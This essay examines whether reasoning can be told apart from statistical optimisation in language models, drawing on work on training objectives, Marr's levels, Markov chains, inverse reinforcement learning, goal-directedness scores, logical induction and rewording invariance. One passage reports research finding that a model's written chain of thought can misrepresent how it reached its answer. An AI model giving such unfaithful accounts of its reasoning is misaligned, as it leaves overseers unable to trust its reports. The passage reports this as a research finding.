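# Can the difference between reasoning and statistical optimisation be measured?

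## What is being compared, and what a measure must do

Reasoning is reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps, each of which supports the next. A statistical objective is a score, computed over data, that a learning process raises or lowers. A common claim about artificial intelligence is that people reason, whereas language models (programs that assign probabilities to the next piece of text and generate text from those probabilities) only optimise a statistical objective. If this difference is real, someone should be able to identify, and ideally measure, something present in a system that reasons and absent from one that only optimises.

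The claim needs a more precise meaning of "reasoning" than the word usually has. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) surveys definitions and finds that most describe reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. One survey it cites also includes informal reasoning, which relies on intuition and experience, and the paper concludes that the field has no clear meaning for the term. The definition above is close to the one in Quanta Magazine's essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), which also requires a sound conclusion. The definition here omits that condition because someone who argues carefully from a false premise is still reasoning.

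Suppose a teacher asks for the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 19. One student pairs 1 with 19, 3 with 17 and so on, gets five pairs of 20, and writes 100. Another found the answer key the night before and also writes 100. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses a student of the second sort to explain why a correct answer can be poor evidence of intelligence. The teacher can tell the two apart by asking for the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 21. The first student can adapt the pairing method by adding the unpaired middle number, 11, to get 121, but the answer key doesn't help the second. A student who remembers that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n* squared falls somewhere between the two, since she recalls the rule but works out the case. Most answers, at least from people, probably mix recall and reasoning in this way.

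### How a language model learns

Before training, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-4's tokeniser, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model then receives the beginning of a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the passage begins "The cat is on the", to use Millière and Buckner's example, the model might give a high probability to "mat". The model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, start at random, so its first predictions are no better than chance. After each prediction, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the prediction closer to the token that actually came next, and repeats this over billions of steps.

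The usual measure of that gap is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next:

loss = −log₂ *p*

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A model that gave "mat" a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, a model that gave it 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits, and one that gave it 1/1024 has a loss of 10. If the model was certain of the right token, the loss is 0. Because the loss is logarithmic, the losses on successive tokens add up to the loss on the whole sequence. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, it gives the sequence a probability of 1/16, and the losses of 1, 2 and 1 bits sum to 4 bits, which is −log₂ of 1/16. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) describes training as a search for the parameters that maximise the summed log probability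 of all the texts in the collection, which is the same as minimising the summed loss.

The lowest possible loss is usually above zero. Suppose that "The cat is on the" continues with "mat" in half of all texts, with "sofa" in a quarter and with "roof" in a quarter. The best possible predictor gives exactly those probabilities, and its average loss is still 1.5 bits. Greater intelligence cannot lower that figure unless something earlier in the text indicates where the cat is. The formula also has no separate term for truth. If three texts in four repeat a mistake, and nothing in the context distinguishes them from the fourth, the loss is lowest when the model gives the mistake a probability of 3/4.

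Developers rarely stop at this stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training raises the predicted score. That score measures how much raters like an answer, and only indirectly whether the answer is true. Reasoning models, which write intermediate text before they answer, undergo another kind of reinforcement learning, often with automatic checks of the final answer. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes a dispute about whether this training makes them more than next-token predictors or is ordinary optimisation with a different score. Under the definition used here, the score is a statistical objective whichever side is right.

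A statistical objective can also take intermediate steps into account. *RLP* (2025) describes a training method in which the model writes a short thought before predicting the next token, and the reward is how much the thought raises the log probability of the actual next token. A thought that raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 would receive a reward of one bit. This objective rewards useful intermediate text and is as statistical as any other.

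### Training and running

The account so far concerns only training. Once a model is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed, as Millière and Buckner point out. The program computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats, with no correct token to compare with its guess and no loss to steer it. Strictly speaking, then, optimisation happens during training, and the trained model runs whatever procedure training produced. Similarly, a schoolchild who practised long division to get good marks is still doing division when she sits the examination.

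The running procedure might itself optimise, for example by searching through possible plans. Researchers would have to study the procedure to find this out, because they could not infer it from the training objective.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) finds that critics often confuse next-token prediction as a way of training a model with next-token prediction as a way of generating text. In the usual form of training, the model always sees the true preceding text, even where its own guess was wrong. When it generates text, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. An experiment can also change one of these and keep the other fixed. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), models were trained to predict several tokens ahead instead of one, but they generated text the same way as before. The paper attributes a change in how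 the models plan, which it calls reverse reasoning, to the difference in training. The training objective therefore affects what a model ends up doing, but the objective's name doesn't describe what the model does.

### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard vocabulary for keeping such statements apart. He proposed that a full account of an information-processing system has three levels: the problem it solves and why (computational), the representations and procedure it uses (algorithmic), and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (implementational). He illustrated these levels with a cash register. In an earlier paper, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), Marr and Poggio described four levels, with mechanisms separate from hardware, and called them nearly independent. They held that the problem determines the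 nature of the computation, while the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms.

| Level | Cash register | Person adding up a bill | Language model given the same bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Addition; the order of the goods makes no difference | The correct total | In training, a high probability for the token that came next; in use, the correct total |
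| Algorithmic | Add the digits from the right and carry | Carrying, counting on, or recalling a familiar sum | An open question: a stored answer, partial sums, a rule of thumb |
| Implementational | Metal wheels or circuits | Neurons | Artificial neurons, computed on chips |

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts the training objective at the computational level, where its counterpart in cognitive science is the best solution to the pressures of an environment. "Reasons", as defined above, belongs to the algorithmic level because it describes the steps between question and answer. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that Marr's levels can be applied to either the learning process or the trained model, and that earlier writers mostly applied them to the learning process, so their "algorithm" was the learning algorithm.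 The two halves of the common claim therefore differ both in level and in what they describe. The first describes the procedure of a finished system, a person, and the second describes the goal of a process that produces systems. This is like contrasting a cash register that carries digits with one whose makers wanted correct totals. Both descriptions may fit the same machine, so a separate argument is needed to show that they ever exclude each other.

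The levels can affect one another, though. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. It also decoded a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Counting and deciphering do not depend on how common the answer is, so the training objective had affected the procedure. The figures are too old to describe current systems, but they show how a claim about an objective can be turned into a testable claim about behaviour.

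### Four contrasts in one phrase

"They only optimise, we reason" can be a claim about the objective, the procedure, the competence or the justification of the answer. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

An objective is what the learning process rewarded. The two students from the example may well share one, since both want good marks, and yet one derives the answer and the other copies it. A difference in objective is therefore not needed for the difference that people have in mind when they call one student a reasoner. Højer's argument shows how easily the two run together. He observes that training a model to match the distribution of its data does not force it to respect logical relations, and he prefers to speak of "inference" where others say "reasoning". He is right that the objective gives no guarantee. But a system can respect a relation that nothing guaranteed, and to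 find out whether a given model does, one has to test it or look inside. (Højer does also cite experiments in which models fail such tests.)

The procedure is what happens between question and answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes research that traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The tracing showed an intermediate result, Texas, before the answer, Austin. This is the right type of evidence for a claim about steps, even if one doubts the tracing method.

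Ku and colleagues borrow from cognitive science the distinction between competence, the range of problems a system can solve under suitable conditions, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A clumsily worded question can hide an ability the system has. The opposite error, crediting a system with an ability it lacks, is at least as common with language models, because the question and its answer may have appeared in the training data.

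Justification concerns the reasons that accompany an answer. It is easy to confuse whether those reasons support the answer with whether they produced it. The student with the answer key could have copied out the pairing argument too, giving a flawless justification that had nothing to do with how she arrived at 100. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* that the chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer, can misrepresent how the model reached its conclusion, even when the prompt contains nothing designed to mislead it. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the written tokens, which carry intermediate results from one computation to the next, from the English meaning that a reader finds in them. The tokens can help the model compute an answer even when their English meaning describes that computation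 poorly.

### Four tests for a measure

Many proposed measures of reasoning fail for reasons that have little to do with the data. Four requirements for such a measure seem fair to both people and models, and none presupposes the answer.

A definition of reasoning must not name a species or a type of machine. Defining it as "thinking logically" breaks this rule if "thinking" tacitly means what humans do, because models then fail by definition and no experiment is needed. Flattering names cause the opposite problem. In 1976, according to Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. Under a neutral definition, even a short theorem-proving program reasons if it goes through the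 right kind of steps, which not everyone will accept.

The measure must also apply to both people and models. Researchers can run a model on the same question a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts, and they can read every internal value of an open model. Brain scanning is much coarser. Keller and Eisenmann put the typical unit of a functional MRI scan at 27 cubic millimetres, which averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Reaction times, which are widely used in research on people, have no obvious equivalent in a program whose speed depends on the hardware. Behaviour on matched problems is the easiest thing to compare, especially because the companies behind many leading models do not release their weights and training data.

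A measure should sort the clear cases correctly. It should give the lowest scores to recitation from memory and to lookup tables, which store an answer for every possible input. Millière and Buckner recall a version that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981, in which a very large, well-funded team writes down in advance a good reply to anything a questioner might say, and a machine retrieves the replies. Most philosophers deny that such a machine would be intelligent, although nobody could tell it from a person by talking to it. The measure should give the highest scores to proving something by deriving each line from earlier ones and checking it. The finished text of a proof is not a clear case of reasoning, since anyone can recite it.

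Block's machine makes it hard to meet both this requirement and the previous one. A measure based on behaviour alone must give the table the same score as the person it imitates, and a measure that examines internal workings is hard to use on people. The difficulty is smaller in practice, because a complete table would be too large to store. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, and even the tiny fraction that make sense would not fit in any physical memory. New questions can therefore rule out a complete table, but they cannot so easily rule out a system that combines a great many stored fragments and patterns, which is the more serious suspicion about language models.

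Finally, the measure must be distinct from accuracy. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which neural networks learned labels that experimenters had randomly assigned to millions of items. The networks recalled the labels very accurately, though there was no principle from which anyone could have reasoned to them. Quanta Magazine reports a less artificial case from the Santa Fe Institute, where the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found that reasoning models did very well on analogy-like visual puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts. The measure can be expected to correlate somewhat with accuracy, because reasoning ought to help with unfamiliar problems, but the two scores must be able to differ. If the first student pairs her odd numbers correctly, miscounts the pairs as six and writes 120, a measure of reasoning should still place her above the student who copied 100.

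## Do the two descriptions exclude each other?

If reasoning and statistical optimisation excluded each other, we could conclude that a language model does not reason just from knowing that it generates text from probabilities, without an experiment. Some writers argue roughly this. Others answer that a brain optimises something too, so the same argument would apply to people. Both arguments rely on descriptions that fit far more systems than these writers have in mind.

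### Seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people and language models arrive at judgements in ways that differ in kind, and that larger models will not close the gap. As part of their case, they describe text generation as a random walk through a network in which each point is a token, with arrows to the tokens that may follow. At each step, the model gives each arrow a probability based on the text so far and picks one. Nothing in this process separates a true continuation from a false one, and an apparent conclusion is only the point where the walk stops. They therefore regard hallucinations, the confident false statements that models sometimes produce, as normal output. On their account, true statements appear when probable text happens to match the facts, or when an outside aid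 such as a document search constrains the model.

They also divide human judgement into seven stages, pair each with a stage of text generation, and find a "fault line" at each stage. The last column below, which is not from the paper, sorts the contrasts by what they concern.

| Fault line | People | Language models | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social experience | Start from text | Input |
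| Parsing | Make out objects, agents and intentions | Cut a string into tokens | Input |
| Experience | Use remembered events, intuitive physics and psychology, learned concepts | Use statistical associations between words | Stored knowledge |
| Motivation | Have emotions, goals and values that steer judgement | Have no aims of their own | Objective |
| Causality | Use causal models and ask what would have happened otherwise | Use correlations in text | Procedure |
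| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an output | Procedure |
| Value | Answer for judgements that have consequences for them | Predict words, with nothing at stake | Responsibility |

Many of these differences are real. A model that reads a transcript cannot hear the speakers' voices, and no model faces social consequences for a bad answer. But differences in input or responsibility don't show that a model lacks the steps between question and answer. A mathematician who hears a problem over the telephone receives only words, and she can still reason about it. She does have a lifetime of experience, though a problem about prime numbers draws on little of it.

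The motivation contrast is weak for a different reason, because it compares a person's motives with the objective used to train a model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe the computation in a model's layers as aiming to minimise predictive error, but that is true only of training.

Causality and metacognition do concern procedure. The paper cites experiments in which models did much worse on unseen or hypothetical causal relationships. These results are evidence that the tested models relied on surface associations, but they can't establish that every system trained on text must do so. According to the paper, models also lack metacognition: they have no internal monitor of uncertainty, and "I'm not sure" is only more text when a model writes it. But knowing the general design of the architecture isn't enough to tell whether some quantity inside a trained model tracks its chance of being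 wrong. That requires examining the model itself.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the practical warning from Quattrociocchi and colleagues that readers may take plausible wording as a substitute for checking, a condition Quattrociocchi and colleagues call "Epistemia". But Cabitza and Colombo object to comparing a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions with a model considered without its training process, its search tools, its users or the organisations that decide what to do with its output. They argue that a good part of the gap between the two comes from this choice of comparison.

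They add that the paper idealises the human side. People often reason from correlations, misread social situations, express badly calibrated confidence and invent respectable reasons for beliefs they formed in other ways. When human knowledge is reliable, it is often because of written records, replication and hostile reviewers. A fairer comparison would give both sides similar support. It might compare a person without notes or colleagues to a bare model, or a scientist in her laboratory to a model with search tools and human reviewers.

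Cabitza and Colombo do not claim in their reply that models reason. They agree that a model has no lived world and bears no responsibility, and they reject the idea that it is a knower comparable to a person. They would rather study the whole practice in which people prompt, check and use generated text. A model could serve that practice as a telescope serves astronomy, without perceiving anything. Studying the practice is a sensible way to find out whether it produces knowledge, but it does little to settle whether a model reasons. A student who works out a sum and throws the paper away has still worked it out, even if nobody checks or uses the result.

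### Markov chains

Cabitza and Colombo also call the random-walk picture "insufficiently discriminating". In the simplest kind of walk over words, the next word depends only on the last one, so the same probabilities follow "bank" whether the story is about a river or a loan. A language model computes its probabilities from the whole context, through many layers, so they differ between the two stories. The formula that Quattrociocchi and colleagues use does condition on all the text so far, but then the walk is the least informative part of the picture. If the model reasons at all, it does so while computing the probabilities, and the picture leaves that computation out.

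Højer gives a more exact version of the argument. A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its present state. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of *V* tokens and can read at most *L* of them at once. Its state is the last *L* tokens, so there are *V*ᴸ possible states, and each leads to others with fixed probabilities. For 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, the number of states is about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. The chain is too large to write out, but it is finite and the description is correct. Højer concludes that apparent logic in a model's output consists of regularities in these probabilities, which come from the training data, and that the model therefore does not reason.

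The trouble is that some systems that plainly do reason, under the definition used here, are Markov chains as well. Take a small theorem-proving program with a fixed amount of memory. It starts with three sentences:

- It is raining.
- If it is raining, the street is wet.
- If the street is wet, the bus is late.

The program's only rule is that wherever its memory holds a sentence A and a sentence "if A, then B", it adds B, unless B is already there. Its first step adds "the street is wet", its second adds "the bus is late", and after that nothing changes. Each state of the memory depends only on the one before, so the program is a Markov chain in which every transition has probability 1. If it chose at random among the sentences it could add, some transitions would have probabilities below 1, but it would still be a Markov chain. If the memory is stored as a string of tokens that the program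 appends to, and the window is long enough to hold the whole argument, the program has exactly the form that Højer ascribes to language models.

A program that recites a memorised proof one token at a time is also a Markov chain. The Markov chain description therefore covers both deriving a proof and reciting one, which a measure of reasoning has to distinguish. It also covers any digital computer that runs without outside input, since its memory is finite. It would cover a brain too if a finite number of states were enough to describe one, though not everyone accepts that. If the conclusion of a generated text is only the last point of a walk, so is an ordinary statement such as "the bus is late".

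Højer could answer that the prover's rule guarantees valid steps, while a model's training does not. This difference is real, but it lies in the particular transition probabilities, so knowing that the system is a Markov chain does not reveal it. He proposes two quantities for how closely a model's probabilities follow logical relations, and their values would differ between models. A guarantee also can't be a condition for reasoning in general, because people often make invalid inferences and we don't conclude that they never reason.

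### Every behaviour optimises something

"Optimises" turns out to be just as accommodating. For any behaviour whatever, one can write down an objective that the behaviour maximises. Let π be a rule that gives the system's action in every situation, and define the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* as:

*R*(*s*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*s*), and 0 otherwise

The system then earns the highest possible reward in every situation, because the reward is for doing what it does anyway.

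A stone dropped from a high tower falls about 4.9 metres in one second, 19.6 metres in two and 44.1 metres in three. If we give the stone one point for each of these distances it reaches at the right time, it scores three out of three. No other path could score more, so by this standard the stone is a perfect optimiser.

The same trick works for a bad chess player. Suppose she gives away her queen on move 12 and resigns on move 40. If the objective awards a point for each move that matches what she would play in that position, she gets a perfect score. A grandmaster who kept the queen would lose a point. "She wants to win" fits her play less well, but it is a much better hypothesis because it is short, could turn out to be false, and predicts something about positions she has never seen. The made-up objective predicts nothing, because we can't write it down until we know all her moves.

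In this thin sense everything optimises, including people, so the word cannot distinguish optimisation from reasoning. The result also weakens the popular reply that a brain merely optimises how readily others accept its output, because some objective fits the brain's behaviour whatever the facts are. To make the reply informative, the person giving it has to show that acceptance predicts people's behaviour better than rival objectives such as accuracy.

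Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find the right objective from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. The set always has many members. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that one is the reward that is zero everywhere, under which no behaviour is better than any other. Less trivial alternatives are also common. A commuter who always takes the coast road may want the view or the quickest route, if the coast road offers both.

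Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, changes nothing about which action is best. Some of it yields to further observation: roadworks on the coast road would soon show whether the commuter cares more about the view or the time. But this test assumes that the commuter chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. Many pairs give exactly the same behaviour. The chess player's moves, for instance, fit each of these accounts:

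- She wants to win, and her planning has certain weaknesses.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these moves whatever the reward.
- She wants to make precisely these moves, and she always succeeds.
- She wants to lose, and she is as bad at losing as the first account makes her at winning.

No number of further games would decide between them, since all four predict the same move in every position.

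Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest account doesn't help to choose among them. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description. Suppose the sensible first account takes 10,000 bits to write down. A few more instructions apply its planner to its reward function, which gives the rule for her moves, and a few more turn that rule into the second account or the third. Those absurd accounts can therefore never be much longer than the sensible one, and they may be a good deal shorter. The fourth is about as long as the first, because it only puts a minus sign in front of the reward and another in front of the planner.

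The proof assumes a programming language in which these small operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with mostly qualitative support, that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of human bias would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number sways the price people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. What people judge to be rational also varies between cultures, and even in one person over time.

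They conclude that anyone who infers aims from behaviour needs assumptions that the behaviour cannot supply. People often agree about what others want, so they presumably share such assumptions. Developers wrote down the training objective for language models, so nobody has to infer it, but nobody wrote one down for the brain. A confident statement about whether people optimise acceptance therefore depends on a prior view of how competently people pursue their aims. The same holds for statements about what a trained model is trying to achieve, if anything, because the written objective was used to train the model and may not be the model's own aim.

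### Giving "optimiser" some content

One way to escape triviality comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. A device is a system described by a mapping from inputs to outputs. An agent is a system described by the function it optimises. An observer who starts with no preference between the two watches the behaviour and applies Bayes' rule:

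P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over all the agents, or all the devices, that the observer considers. A description that needs a long, specific list of reactions gets little weight because there are very many such lists.

In one of Orseau and colleagues' informal examples, saying that a stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win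 at Go" is very short.

They also tested the calculation on a triangle that moves through a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts to the cell in front of it and to its own last move. About 10¹⁴ such devices are possible, even without random errors. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The numbers below are negative natural logarithms of the two probabilities, so a lower number means a better description.

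| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Towards magenta, then to green | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, slightly |

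For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of the agent description. But the results depend on the observer's assumptions. In the fifth row, the agent description allows the triangle to change its goal on the way. If the goal has to stay fixed, the agent description's figure rises to 92.14, and the same path counts as the work of a device. The observer must also supply the list of possible goals, a model of the surroundings and the prior weights. With one natural choice of weights for devices, almost everything may look like an agent, and Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising the agent descriptions to compensate.

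"Agents and Devices" states that every physical system can be described as either an agent or a device, and that the calculation only indicates how much sense each description makes to a given observer. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, is easy to describe as an optimiser, yet it works by reacting to the current position. A strong result for "agent" therefore doesn't show whether a chain of steps led to the move.

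MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a graded score instead. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, indicates how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The calculation runs as follows:

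1. Choose a goal, here getting the cheese.
2. Construct a range of model mice that pursue it with every degree of competence but are otherwise as random as possible.
3. Pick the one that best predicts the real mouse. It also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.
4. Compute the average log probability that it gives to the real mouse's choices: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
5. Subtract the figure for random guessing, ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

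The score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that picks sides at random scores 0, as does any system that cannot affect the outcome. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because avoiding it every time is not accidental either. When MacDermott and colleagues made a goal easier to reach in a small grid world, the score of the best strategy for that goal fell, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence that the system was aiming for it.

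Measuring a system against its own actions brings back the made-up objective from the chess example. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for pursuing those actions, given a rich enough choice of goals. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little. One would have to score it on something the text brings about, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a listener accepts an answer. A researcher could score a person the same way, which makes the measure more even-handed than most. But it requires trying out different ways of behaving in the same surroundings, which is much harder to arrange for human conversation than for a grid.

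The score also depends on the situations a system happens to encounter, so two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that inspecting the learned algorithm could avoid some of these problems, although they considered such methods immature at the time.

### Betting prices that come to respect logic

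This shows only that the usual arguments for keeping optimisation and logic apart fail, not that the two can be combined in one system. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a more constructive result. It addresses how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted.

Ordinary probability theory cannot describe such a reasoner. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. That fact follows logically from every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly coherent reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation.

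Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices instead. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and a probability of 50% means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven statements day by day. Traders may use any strategy whose computing time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

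This condition penalises illogical beliefs. Suppose the prover has shown that A implies B, but the reasoner still prices A at 60 cents and B at 50. A trader sells one share in A and buys one in B, keeping the 10-cent difference. If both statements are true, the two payments cancel, and if both are false, no one pays anything. If only B is true, the trader gains another dollar. The proof rules out the case in which only A is true. The trader therefore makes at least 10 cents without risk, and if the reasoner repeats this mistake for ever, the profit has no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices settle in the long run and that the final prices obey the laws of probability and logic. They also prove that a computable algorithm can meet the condition.

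The prices can become accurate before the proofs arrive. Suppose an efficient program produces one true theorem a day, and the theorem prover takes years to prove each one. If the reasoner kept pricing new theorems at 90 cents, a trader could buy every one, wait for the proofs and make 10 cents on each, so the price of each day's new theorem has to approach a dollar. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. Where no efficient method predicts the answer, the prices come to match the frequency with which similar claims are true. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular one is a 7.

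The condition contains no rule of inference. It depends only on how bets on the beliefs turn out, but beliefs that satisfy it must eventually conform to logic. So a system can conform to logic because it meets a purely statistical standard, which refutes the general claim that the two descriptions exclude each other. This does not show that the system reasons in the sense of going through supporting steps. Hardy trusts an unproved claim because of Ramanujan's record, and may have no idea how a proof would go. The guarantees also hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

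Much depends on what settles the bets. A theorem prover settles a logical inductor's bets, so the inductor eventually loses money on a price that conflicts with a proof. In next-token training, the bets are settled by whatever someone wrote, including common mistakes. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks of the final answer is somewhat closer to the logical inductor, but it also rewards a model that reaches the right answer by bad steps.

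## Formal definitions of reasoning that give a number

A program that derives a proof and a program that recites one can both be described as a "Markov chain" or an "optimiser". A definition that measures reasoning would have to give the two programs different scores. Four proposals are precise enough to check against the requirements set out earlier: a measure should be neutral between kinds of system, apply to people and models alike, sort the clear cases correctly and be distinct from accuracy. The proposals define reasoning, or something close to it, by whether a system's answers survive a change of wording, whether it searches for as long as the problem requires, how many more questions it answers than it could store answers to, and how little experience it needs to learn a new task.

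### Answers that survive rewording

Renaming the people in a valid argument or reordering its premises leaves it valid. Højer defines two quantities based on this idea. Both use κ(· | *x*), the probabilities that a model gives to the possible next tokens after a text *x*.

Let *T* be a set of changes that preserve the logic of a text. The model's shift is at most ε if, for every change *t* in *T*,

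TV(κ(· | *x*), κ(· | *t*(*x*))) ≤ ε

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each token. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when no token has a nonzero probability in both.

The other quantity concerns valid inferences. Take a rule such as modus ponens, which allows one to infer B from A and "if A, then B". The model's shortfall from certainty is at most δ if it gives every conclusion *y* that follows from *x* by the rule a probability of at least 1 − δ:

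κ(*y* | *x*) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose the correct answer to a question is "yes". In one wording, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. With different names in the story, it gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The shift is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The shortfall is 0.1 in the first wording and 0.3 in the second. δ is the larger value, 0.3, because it must cover the worst case.

The shift can't exceed the shortfall. If a model gives the valid answer a probability of at least 0.7 in every wording, any two wordings share at least 0.7 of their probability, so the shift is at most 0.3. But a model that gives the valid answer, "yes", a probability of 0.2 in every wording has a shortfall of 0.8 even though its shift is 0. So the shift is distinct from accuracy, as a measure of reasoning should be, while the shortfall is more or less an accuracy score for the model's worst wording.

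Nobody can try every rewording, so an experiment gives only a lower limit for ε. "Yes" and "certainly" are different tokens, so a switch between them is a shift under the formula, even though the answer means the same. The size of the shift also depends on how the program picks tokens. If it always takes the most probable token, 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1 and the shift of 0.2 disappears. But if the probabilities of "yes" are 0.51 and 0.49, a shift of 0.02 becomes a shift of 1.

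Researchers can calculate the shift for people too. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups to choose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
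| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. The shift is ½(0.50 + 0.50) = 0.5. The shortfall is undefined here because both options save 200 people on average, so logic favours neither.

The percentages are frequencies in two groups, not one person's probabilities. Everyone in the first group may have had a 0.72 chance of choosing the certain option, or 72% of them may have been sure to choose it. But if both groups came from the same population, the average size of individual shifts must be at least 0.5, apart from sampling error. It could be larger, because people who shift in opposite directions cancel out in the group percentages.

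The two wordings may not be quite equivalent, since some readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200". The score therefore depends on someone's decision about which changes preserve the logic. The participants were also stating a preference, not drawing a conclusion, so the result is weak evidence of how well they reason. But Højer notes that when critics deny that models reason, it is usually because irrelevant changes affect the models' answers. The disease problem makes it hard to apply that standard strictly without also denying that people reason.

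A more serious defect of invariance as a measure of reasoning is that a small shift does not show how the system reached its answer. A lookup table that stores the right answer under every wording has a shift of 0 and a shortfall of 0, so it scores better than a careful person who sometimes slips. A program that always prints "yes" does equally well if every question in the test is a valid inference. Adding invalid arguments to the test would lower that program's score, but not the table's. A large shift is still a useful warning that something irrelevant affected the answer. Højer himself says that the quantities would only illustrate how stable a model's probabilities are. He plans to train small models on artificial data whose logical structure he controls, to see how both quantities respond.

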